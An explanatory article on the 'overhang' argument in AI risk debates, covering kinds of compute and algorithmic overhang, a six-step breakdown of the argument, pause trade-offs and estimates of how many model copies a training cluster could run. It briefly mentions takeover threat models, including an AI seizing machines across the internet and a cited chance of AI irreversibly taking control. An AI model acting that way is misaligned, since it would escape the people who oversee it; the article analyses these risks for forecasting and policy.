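# The Overhang Argument for AI Risk: Its Steps, Its Assumptions and Its Weak Points

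## What "overhang" means

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips or better algorithms, that could quickly make AI systems more capable or more numerous once they are put to use. According to the overhang argument, such a sudden change could end in catastrophe because the people responsible for safety would have too little time to react. Forecasters use the argument to explain how danger might arrive suddenly. Opponents of a pause in AI development use it to claim that a pause would only make progress faster later. Some people add that a reckless rival will build larger systems anyway, so careful developers should build them first. The strength of this reasoning depends on what the unused resources are, and writers have used the word "overhang" to mean quite different things.

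### Compute and how to count it

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on a large body of data. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less hardware. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, guessed that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took about 10,000 processors to train and about 8 to run. The commenter added, as a rule of thumb, that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run. Training computation grows faster because developers usually give a larger model proportionally more data as well. So the gap between the computation needed for training and for running widens as models grow.

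"Compute" is the usual word for the amount of calculation, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days at full use to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers compare such quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP is two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, larger than a run of 10²⁶.

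Better algorithms do the same job with fewer operations, sometimes far fewer. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, cites an example from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The product of the two is the growth in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date (here 1988). Because this is a single benchmark for planning software, it doesn't show how much AI algorithms can still improve.

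### Chips ahead of software

An early use of the term comes from Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses an argument by several prominent AI researchers that processors more powerful than the human brain will become cheap within a few decades and human-level software will follow within about two more, so human-level AI will exist before 2060. A "singularity" here is a rapid, self-feeding growth of machine intelligence beyond the human level. Sandberg explained their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), the day after they presented the work at a conference.

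They doubted the middle step, that cheap hardware leads to good software. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. Sandberg wrote that the work may be serial, requiring rare insights and slow experiments that each have to finish before the next can start. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten.

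Sandberg then compared two worlds. In one, hardware is the bottleneck. The first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so little will remain for extra copies, and an intelligence explosion can go no faster than hardware grows. In the other, software is the bottleneck, and hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough for human-level AI. When somebody finds the missing insight, there is a "hardware overhang", and the makers can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version of it. Sandberg concluded that a pessimist about software should expect a late and very sharp transition, and he found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a late but smooth one.

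This conclusion assumes that an AI's effective intelligence grows in proportion to its hardware, and that the last insight arrives all at once. Sandberg also drew a policy lesson that anticipated the later debate over pauses. If a late, sharp transition is the dangerous kind, the options include removing the software limits early, building institutions to prepare for a surprise, and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law" (the steady doubling of the computing power a given sum buys). He thought all of these would be very hard to do.

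Others soon repeated the idea in stronger terms. The blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a version in which every year without the right algorithm adds to a "massive hardware overhang", so the first AI will probably run on a machine several orders of magnitude faster than it needs. In that version, the overhang also includes other people's computers, since the AI could take over machines across the internet.

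Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the same thing a "computing overhang". They pictured software being copied across plentiful, cheap hardware until AIs outnumber humans, with some running thousands or millions of times faster than people think. They distinguished this from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. An overhang doesn't require this loop, because copying the software is enough.

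Bostrom gave the idea a place in a wider theory in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the equation at the centre of the relevant chapter:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Unused hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Bostrom also described a content overhang, meaning internet text and other writing that a system could absorb once it reads as well as a person, and an algorithm overhang, meaning improvements already designed but not yet in use. A participant in the discussion under the guide objected that these are one-off gains that developers have probably used up, because a team on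 its way to human-level AI would surely buy cheap hardware long before it got there. The participant was right at least that an overhang, unlike a continuing trend, can be used up, but how much of it would remain is an empirical question.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably a great many. AI Impacts also described the alternative, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare.

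### From missing software to missing permission

In the sense described so far, chips accumulate because an algorithm is missing, and nobody is deliberately holding back. The word acquired a second use when people began to propose limits on training large models. In this use, laboratories lack permission rather than an algorithm. A 2023 AI Impacts post defined an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories "could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to", mainly by using more compute in training. This kind of overhang can be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. If a rule caps every training run at 10²⁶ FLOP while the largest laboratory could manage 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

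The two uses differ in what would release the stock. In the older use, it is a discovery, which no one can schedule. In the newer use, it is the end or evasion of a rule, and officials have some influence over both. A rule can end suddenly or be loosened gradually. AI Impacts therefore called it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI progress would be bad for safety because it creates an overhang. For instance, a policy that makes chips more expensive doesn't build up the relevant kind of stock.

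The older use of "overhang", to mean that inference is cheap, has become less common but has not disappeared. Replying to the reader who had compared the cost of training GPT-4 with the cost of running it, AI Impacts agreed that people had used the word this way, but thought this was less common by then. It still considered the gap worth noticing, because a single training run can take the world from nobody having a certain capability to anyone with the model's weights being able to run it many times over.

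### Three stocks in one data centre

It helps to keep separate names for the things that writers have called an overhang.

A **run-time overhang** exists if, when a capable system first appears, there is already enough hardware to run very many copies of it. If owners could use *H* chips to run the system and each copy needs *h* chips, the overhang is *H*/*h* copies. Owners may also use the same chips to run fewer copies faster.

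A **training-compute overhang** exists when developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Its size in orders of magnitude is log₁₀(*C*₁/*C*₀), where *C*₀ is the compute used in the largest run so far and *C*₁ is the compute a developer could soon put into one run. There is no agreed definition of "soon", although the length of that interval matters a good deal in an argument about whether safeguards can keep up.

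An **algorithmic overhang** exists if algorithms that researchers have not yet discovered or applied would get much more capability from existing hardware. Its size is the factor by which those algorithms would multiply effective compute. Unlike the number of chips, this factor can only be guessed until somebody finds the algorithms. LessWrong's entry uses "computing overhang" in roughly this sense, for cases where new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones.

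The data centre with 10,000 chips can illustrate how the three differ. Suppose that a law limits each training run to 1,000 chips, that training always takes the same number of days, and that an undiscovered method would let developers train and run systems with a tenth of the computation. At first no capable system exists. Then the law ends, and the owner trains one on all 10,000 chips. Each copy needs 8 chips to run. Later, a researcher discovers the more efficient method.

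| Moment | Run-time overhang | Training-compute overhang | Algorithmic overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a capable system exists | None yet: the chips are there, but there is nothing to copy | One order of magnitude (10,000 chips against 1,000) | Tenfold, unknown to anyone |
| After training on all the chips | 1,250 copies | None within this building | Still tenfold and unknown |
| After the efficiency discovery | 12,500 copies | None within this building | Used up, unless more improvements remain |

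When the owner trains the system, the training-compute overhang disappears and a run-time overhang appears on the same chips. Two people could therefore describe this building on the same day, one saying that "the overhang" has gone and the other that it has just arrived, and both could be right. The discovery then lets the same chips run ten times as many copies. The owner could instead use it to train a new model with ten times the effective compute of the last one, but the chips cannot do both at once.

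The stocks also affect one another. As the reader of *Cruxes for overhang* pointed out, a cap on training that leaves chip production alone lets hardware accumulate, and copies of a model could later run on it. A commenter on the same piece on LessWrong worried that a cap might also release an "efficiency overhang". Developers who can count on more compute every year have little reason to look for efficiency gains that are hard to find. If a cap forced them to look, any new methods that also worked at large scale would make models even more capable once the cap was gone. So a policy that builds up one stock may draw down another, and its net effect is hard to judge from any single figure.

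Writers sometimes use "capability overhang" for a gap different from any of these, between what deployed AI systems can already do and what people use them for. Suppose a firm rents one copy of the model in the data centre and uses it only to draft letters, when it could also check the accounts. If the firm learns to use it for both, the economic effect of AI grows, perhaps fast. But the model is no more capable than before, and the firm has needed no extra chips, training or algorithms. A halt to training would not enlarge this gap, and would give users time to close it.

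### Define it or avoid it

In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he had seen researchers use several definitions of the term. When he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, one could train such an AI on very little hardware. He thought forecasts and decisions should consider how much hardware a laboratory uses now and how much it could use if it wanted to, rather than how much exists in the world. If the field had to settle on one meaning, he would choose the training-compute sense, which is the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly grow. He would prefer that people define the term each time they use it, or avoid it.

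One commenter rejected the dismissal, arguing that it is both intelligible and important to ask whether the world is one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI on a far smaller budget than the largest training runs to date. Stein-Perlman's objection doesn't apply to this question about algorithmic overhang, because he was talking about arbitrarily good insights and the question concerns ones that researchers might realistically have soon. Another commenter admitted to using "overhang" in at least seven ways, including for the chance that a few hackers in a garage produce a breakthrough and the chance that controls on compute would change the course of research.

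The confusion can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One example is "shorter timelines mean less overhang", an idea that a commenter under the post tentatively connected with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. (Timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level.) The sentence is true of run-time overhang, other things being equal, because the world adds chips every year and fewer will exist when a capable system arrives if it arrives early.

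The claim is doubtful for algorithmic overhang, the gap between the first human-level AI and a more efficient design that could get more intelligence from the same training compute. Developers who succeed early will presumably have used cruder methods, which leave more improvements to find and would make the gap larger. The same commenter, however, thought it "quite straightforward" that the claim holds for this gap.

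When the timeline is short, the size of the training-compute overhang depends on why it is short. Developers may be close to capable AI because they already put every chip they can get into training, in which case the overhang is small. Or they may be close because present algorithms would suffice if someone ordered a much larger training run, in which case the timeline is short because the overhang is large. The second case is nearly what the commenter, elsewhere in the same reply, called a "pre-AGI compute overhang" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks).

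## The argument written out step by step

Splitting the overhang argument into six claims makes it easier to see which of them a critic denies and what a supporter still has to defend. One critic may doubt that unused chips would pile up during a pause, while another expects them to pile up but thinks society would cope.

1. A stock of unused chips or algorithms builds up. This is false if developers put new chips and methods to work about as fast as they get them, or if chip makers cut production once a pause has shrunk their sales.
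2. Something releases the stock suddenly. This is false if officials relax a limit in stages, or if the missing insight turns out to be many small ones that researchers find over several years.
3. The stock turns into capability quickly. This is false if developers still have to build data centres, run experiments and train intermediate models one after another.
4. The gain passes a dangerous level. This is false if the jump ends below that level. It also fails if AI systems were past the level before the release, because then the overhang did not take them there.
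5. Safeguards cannot respond in time and catastrophe follows. This is false if developers and institutions can notice the danger and act on it while the jump is still under way, or if they prepared beforehand.
6. Steady scaling would have been safer. This is false if the steady path leads to equally dangerous systems, only sooner and with no better safeguards.

Steps 1 to 5 make up the forecast version, whose conclusion is that an overhang makes catastrophe more likely. The policy version adds step 6, and its conclusion is that nobody should pause or slow AI development. Step 6 requires a comparison with a world where developers never paused and reached the same capabilities earlier, but steps 1 to 5 don't cover the risk in that world.

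One can therefore consistently accept the forecast and reject the policy. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, does both. It warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute idle, which it compares to "dry tinder", and that a very fast takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) could follow once the agreement dissolved. It still recommends pacing, which means deliberately moderating how soon developers reach the most advanced capability levels. To address the idle compute, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which targets step 1 and leaves the agreement in place.

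### Which stock fits which step

The three kinds of overhang do not support the same steps equally well.

| Kind | Steps it makes easier to defend | Steps it makes harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time overhang | 1 to 3: the chips that trained a model can run many copies as soon as training ends | 4: extra copies are not individually more capable. 6: steady scaling also produces this stock |
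| Training-compute overhang | 1: chips accumulate if a cap limits training but not chip production. 6: the pause itself creates the stock | 3: a much larger training run takes time to prepare and finish. 5: if the limit ends on schedule, everyone can prepare for the date |
| Algorithmic overhang | 5: a discovery may come without warning | 1 and 2: nobody can measure the stock or show that a single insight would release it |

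An argument against pausing fits training-compute overhang best, but the most alarming descriptions of a sudden release, starting with Sandberg's, concern the other two kinds. Someone who uses one kind of overhang to support step 6 and another to support steps 2 and 3 has not shown that any single kind satisfies all six steps.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, quantifies the trade-off between stocks. It treats AI capability as the sum of the logarithms of money invested, computation per dollar, and capability per unit of computation. In the model, an explosive takeoff starts when this sum reaches a fixed level. Developers who reach that level by spending heavily have relied less on better software, so more software improvements remain for AI researchers to find once the takeoff begins.

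When the post's author tripled the rate at which developers use up the room for more investment before the takeoff, the maximum speed of the takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Most of this increase came from assuming that a larger training computer can afterwards run more AI researchers. Without that assumption, the speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. The author described these numbers as much more illustrative than predictive, and they are far too large to take literally.

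The model gives mixed support to step 6. A pause in software research would leave a larger software overhang and make the takeoff faster, as opponents of a pause fear. But faster spending on training runs, which is what many people mean by scaling, would do the same. A commenter objected that the room for investment doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, rather than staying fixed. If so, the model underestimates the benefits of spending early.

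### How the probabilities combine

The forecast version holds only if all five of its steps do, so its probability is a product:

P(1 to 5) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the third factor is the probability that the stock turns into capability quickly, given that it has built up and that something has released it suddenly. If each factor is 80%, the product is about 33%. If one factor falls to 20% and the others stay at 80%, the product is about 8%. The argument as a whole can never be more probable than its least probable factor, however sure one is of the rest.

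This arithmetic is easy to misuse because people tend to estimate each step on its own, without assuming that the earlier steps hold. Steps 3, 4 and 5, for example, may all depend on whether AI progress is abrupt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and that each of the three steps has a 90% chance of holding if progress is abrupt and a 10% chance if it is smooth. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct figure is 36.5%, because the steps tend to hold or fail together.

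The number of steps also affects the final probability. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, so a critic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into many small steps and still giving each one a moderate probability. This mistake is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Smaller steps should get higher probabilities. For example, if someone splits a step with an 80% chance into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%.

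Even if the product is low, the risk of catastrophe by other routes could still be high. For illustration, the AI Futures Project supposed that a takeoff at full speed, with no pause and so no stock left over from one, would carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The point does not depend on that number. Refuting the overhang argument would remove one reason for fear without showing that AI development is safe.

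### Four claims about a pause

"A pause would create an overhang" can lead to several conclusions. The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in 2023 and published in 2024, distinguishes four claims that people make:

- A pause does more harm than good.
- A pause does less good than a naive estimate suggests.
- People should not try to coordinate or enforce a pause, because the attempt would have harmful effects on public relations.
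- People should not try, because the same effort would achieve more if they directed it at something else.

The claims about public relations and better uses of effort concern the work of bringing about a pause, and they could be true even if no overhang ever formed. Only the claim that a pause does net harm depends on step 6. The claim that a pause does less good than it seems requires only some chance of a harmful rebound, and a person can hold it while strongly supporting a pause. People in a debate can be tempted to defend this modest claim and then draw the conclusion that follows only from net harm.

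The essay breaks the claim that a pause would do net harm into two beliefs. The first is that most progress in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) will come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that capabilities would rebound so fast after a pause that alignment would be less advanced at any given level of capability than if nobody had paused.

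The case for the second belief goes roughly like this. Suppose capability rises from 0 to 10 points over ten periods. Gaining one point in each period seems better than staying at 0 for nine periods and gaining all ten points in the last, because the steady path allows more time with powerful models. The author does not think this is crazy, but points out that it rests on three assumptions. The first is that danger begins at 10 points rather than at 9, 7 or 2. The second is that capability catches up fully after a pause, although a pause would probably reduce investment in chips, research and staff. The third is that what people learn from harmless models remains true of dangerous ones.

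Even if all this is granted, the argument works only if the rebound is very quick. People who expect to learn most from advanced models often expect the last stretch before superhuman AI to take only a couple of years. If using up the overhang also took a couple of years, they would lose none of that time. The author thinks they would lose much of it only if the overhang disappeared within months, or a year at most.

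Suppose, using invented figures, that the last stretch takes 24 months under steady scaling and 6 months after a three-year pause. With the pause, safety researchers lose 18 months with advanced models and gain 36 months with weaker ones. The pause helps them overall if a month with the weaker models is worth more than half a month with the advanced ones. If the last stretch takes 18 months after the pause instead of 6, they lose only 6 months with advanced models, so a month with the weaker models has to be worth only more than a sixth of a month with the advanced ones.

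### Time first, speed afterwards

The author objects more generally that the claim that a pause does net harm gives more weight to a second-order effect than to a first-order one. The first-order effect of a pause is extra time, and the overhang changes only how fast AI develops afterward. A second-order effect is sometimes larger, but the author thinks we should presume it isn't until we have looked at the details.

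This is a fair rule about who has to produce the figures, but it is little help in predicting them, since a "second-order" effect comes later in a causal chain and can still be large. The rule is most convincing for short pauses, when little stock has had time to build up, but the stock may keep growing during a long pause.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries that agree to stop advancing AI. One is six months ahead, and the other would need 12 months of full-speed work to catch up if the leader stood still. Both stop, but they keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. After 24 months the gap in capability is the same, but the follower could now close it in secret in 5.74 months, so the leader has less than half as long to discover the breach and respond. This supports steps 1 and 5, since the stock of compute grows and the time to respond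 falls. But the scenario is illustrative, and it assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the laboratories do, an assumption that *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes. The two countries have also had two years for safety research by then.

The value of the extra time depends on when superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived. The essay's author notes that a pause most clearly gains time if such AI would have arrived before the pause ended. Someone who thinks this unlikely should expect less benefit from pausing now, with or without an overhang.

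### Whether speed itself is dangerous

Step 6 also needs a reason why a fast climb should be more dangerous than a slow climb to the same height. Some standard models of technological risk provide no such reason. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes the risk of being at a certain level of technology, which adds up for as long as the world stays there, from the risk of moving to a new level. Faster progress reduces the first risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. It leaves the total of the second unchanged if each new technology carries its own fixed chance of disaster.

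This gives people a reason to oppose a pause without mentioning overhangs, because waiting at a dangerous level is dangerous. A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the basic result in the earlier version applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together, so it doesn't cover a pause in advanced AI during which safety research continues.

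Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applied the same distinction to a pause in AI. Gan modelled a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and, following the AI Futures Project's example, carries a 75% risk. To isolate the effect of timing, Gan supposed that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause then changes the risk in two ways. People live with the current AI model for another year, and afterwards developers move through the later, more dangerous levels faster than they would have without the pause, because they have more compute.

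If the pause comes at the start, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) and the faster climb afterwards removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous AI model, and one that starts from month 12.8 onwards raises the risk. In this calculation, the faster climb after a pause reduces the risk, which is the opposite of the overhang argument's conclusion.

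The result depends on how risk varies with speed. Gan assumed that the monthly risk from advancing is proportional to the rate of advance. A 10-point climb then carries the same total risk from advancing, whatever the speed, because going five times as fast means five times the monthly risk for a fifth of the time. If the monthly risk instead grows with the square of the speed, a faster climb carries more total risk. At one point a month, the climb takes 10 months at 1 unit of risk each, or 10 units in all. At five points a month, it takes 2 months at 25 units each, or 50 units. Gan acknowledged that if risk rises more than proportionally with speed, a fast rebound could make a pause harmful, and called this "the overhang worry".

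Step 5 gives a reason to expect such a relationship. If an institution needs three months to deal with a new danger, it can keep up with one new danger every six months but not with one every six weeks. So the policy version needs some claim about response time, even when the argument is mainly about chips.

### A break-even sum

With a few made-up numbers, one can calculate how likely a jump must be before a pause becomes the worse choice. Suppose that steady scaling carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A pause carries a 15% risk if no overhang jump follows it and a 30% risk if one does. If *p* is the probability of a jump, the risk of pausing is

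15% + *p* × (30% − 15%)

This equals 20% when *p* is one third, so the pause is better only if the probability of a jump is below one third. The calculation leaves out the benefits people lose by waiting and anything a rival does in the meantime.

In this example, the forecast version is true whatever the value of *p*, because a jump doubles the risk of pausing. The policy version is true only if *p* is above one third. If *p* is one fifth, pausing carries an 18% risk. The overhang cancels three of the five percentage points of risk reduction that a naive estimate would credit to the pause, but pausing is still safer than not pausing.

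For any three risks, the break-even probability is

*p*\* = (steady − pause without jump) / (pause with jump − pause without jump)

The threshold depends on how much the pause reduces risk when there is no jump. If safety researchers use the time badly and the risk without a jump is 19% instead of 15%, the threshold drops from one third to one eleventh. If they use it well and the risk is 10%, the threshold rises to one half. Two people who agree about chips, algorithms and the chance of a jump can therefore still disagree about pausing because they disagree about what safety research can achieve with weaker models.

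The 20% for steady scaling is no more certain than the other figures, and it may depend on *p*. Someone who expects a jump because AI progress tends to be abrupt should probably raise this figure too, since steady investment could also produce abrupt gains. If steady scaling carries a 25% risk and the figures for the pause stay the same, a pause is better unless the probability of a jump exceeds two thirds.

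## Hardware already in place when a capable system arrives

Step 1 of the argument (a stock builds up) needs few assumptions for run-time overhang, because the chips that trained a capable AI system can afterwards run copies of it. The number of copies follows from two rules of thumb about how much compute it takes to train a model and to run it.

### Counting the copies

Let *N* be the number of parameters (weights) in the model and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A running model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes, or 2*N* operations. Training includes this work and adds a pass backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4*N* operations. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token, and 6*ND* for the whole run.

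If the run lasted *T* seconds, the cluster (the group of chips that did the training) performed 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Afterwards it can generate text at 2*N* operations per token:

tokens per second = (6*ND*/*T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*/*T*

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a LessWrong post, derives the same result. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but its developer also needed a bigger cluster to train it in the same time, so the size of the model cancels out.

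Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The cluster can then generate about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough to run about 58,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Working around the clock, these copies put in as many hours as about 240,000 people with a 40-hour week. The inputs are illustrative. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train its language model Llama 3, but the 90 days and the 100 tokens a second are round numbers.

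A cluster used for a larger training run can run more copies of the trained model. A run with 100 times the computation would typically use about 10 times the data on a model 10 times as large. If it also took 90 days, its cluster could run 10 times as many copies.

Another forum post, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, bases its estimate on different hardware, multiplying the number of chips in a Llama 3 training cluster by the number of tokens each chip can generate.

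| Estimate | Hardware | Tokens per second | Speed of each copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | One cluster that trained a model in 90 days | 5.8 million | 100 tokens a second | 58,000 |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* | 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 48 million | 40 tokens a second | 1.2 million |
| *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* | A quarter of the world's AI chips at the time | 23 million | 50 tokens a second | About 500,000 |

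The 1.2 million figure is high mainly because it pairs a fairly small model (70 billion parameters) with a large cluster. By the formula, a cluster that can generate 48 million tokens a second could have trained that model in about 11 days. Meta was still training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time, and the same chips could run far fewer copies of it. The estimate in the last row assumes that a quarter of the world's AI chips spend a year training one enormous model and then run it. It is intended as a rough lower bound, since those chips could run more copies of a smaller model.

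### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it, which usually overstates their efficiency in running it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an efficiency of 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward success, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. It uses lower figures here because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. If running is a third as efficient as training, the 58,000 copies become about 19,000. Some techniques can raise the number, such as running the model with less precise arithmetic or training a smaller model to imitate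 it.

Long reasoning matters more. A model can write out its thoughts step by step, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Train once, deploy many*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists both as ways to get the same performance with less training and more computation at run time. If a system reaches the capable level only by writing 1,000 times as many tokens per task, the illustrative cluster does the work of 58 copies instead of 58,000.

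Reinforcement learning also changes the ratio between training and running compute, because developers use much of the training compute on attempts that the model generates itself. The size of the original data set is then no longer a good measure of training compute, so a safer formula is *C*/(2*NT*), where *C* is the total number of operations in the training run. The ratio can also shift between model generations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* links GPT-5's smaller final run to OpenAI's work on post-training, which is everything after pre-training, and predicts that the company will later return to larger runs. Because reinforcement learning involves running the model many times, a developer may already be running thousands of copies before training ends. That makes the arrival of many copies somewhat less sudden than the formula suggests.

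### Idle chips and busy chips

Computing capacity is scarce in late 2026, even though the word "overhang" suggests a stock of unused chips. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told investors that its customers want more computing than it can supply. *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that the company secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this capacity cost so much more than long-term supply that it was the main reason for an operating loss.

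Old chips are in demand too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that Nvidia's six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives different percentages but also shows an increase. It adds that rents for two newer chips fell by about 23% early in the year before recovering, so the shortage can ease within months.

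Memory is perhaps the tightest constraint. AI chips need fast memory for both training and running models, and AI data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's supply of the main type of memory chip this year, according to a projection in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the manufacturer SK Hynix has sold its output through 2029 and expects supply to fall short of demand through 2030. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that server makers have raised prices by as much as that months after customers signed contracts, and that financial firms are still paying. This suggests that these buyers have few chips to spare.

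The evidence on electricity is weaker. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data centres, but TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* points out that developers have reason to apply for more than they will build. These figures also don't measure how many installed chips lack power. Chips without power are idle, but new software could not make use of them.

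So step 1 is false today if it means that large numbers of working chips sit unused. But run-time overhang doesn't require idle chips. AI Impacts defined it in terms of hardware that owners can divert to powerful AI systems, and owners can reassign chips that are already in use. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has also built software that assigns work across four families of chips from different suppliers.

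The cost of diverting chips depends on what they were being used for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers, at least 66% on training, research and internal use, and up to 7% on free access. Revenue was $16.3 billion and serving customers cost $2.4 billion, so diverting a dollar's worth of compute from paying customers would lose nearly $7 in revenue on average. The loss would be smaller at first, because Anthropic could drop its least profitable customers first. Diverting chips from research would not reduce current revenue, but it would delay the next model.

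A developer's whole fleet of chips is also much larger than the cluster for one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its fleet for research and training in 2025 and half for running models for users. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, while the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. They found shares of 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

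Combining the OpenAI figures suggests that final runs would take about 5% of a year's compute. A single 90-day run using all of that would occupy about a fifth of the fleet. The whole fleet could then run about five times as many copies as the training cluster, or 290,000 in the illustration. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from two years and assumes that every chip has enough memory to help run the model.

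### Training frees its own hardware

Some people who worried about run-time overhang once hoped to avoid it by advancing AI so fast that the smartest systems would always need nearly all the world's hardware, as in Sandberg's hardware-limited world. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that argues against racing, replies that the bottleneck may be the compute for building AI systems rather than for running them. In that case, finishing training frees a large amount of hardware, which can run many fast copies of the new system.

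This reply seems right for current language models, and it explains how a large run-time overhang can exist as soon as training ends, even if training used every chip. It would fail for a system that needed most of its training cluster to run a single copy, perhaps because it reasoned at enormous length. It also assumes that the developer doesn't immediately start training the next model on the same chips, which the developer could well prefer.

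The developer would probably not lose the chips when the run ends. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic rents most of its hardware, but its contracts with Google and Amazon run for years and require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. Developers also plan for running their models. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* notes that running a model over its lifetime often takes far more total computation than training it.

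Steps 1 and 2 can therefore hold without a pause, a change in the law or a new algorithm. The release is unusual in that the developer chooses its date. Limiting the number of copies in the first months could soften its effect.

### Many workers at once

The developer suddenly gains tens of thousands of workers, each about as able as the first. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that a million copies could together form a "collective superintelligence". Commenters under the post doubted this. One wrote that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 working together do not seem to make anything as clever as a model several generations later. The commenter expected copies to combine much as people do in organisations, which do more work than one able member but don't become much smarter.

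Identical copies have one clear advantage over human staff, which is that when one learns something useful, the developer can update the weights and send the change to all the others, perhaps every hour. A critic replied that training a model on one task tends to make it worse at unrelated ones, so a large workforce would do better with specialists, which would no longer share the same weights. Copies within each speciality could still share updates. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, whereas a varied group of people can catch one another's mistakes. The commenters argued from general experience with machine learning and offered no measurements of large groups of copies.

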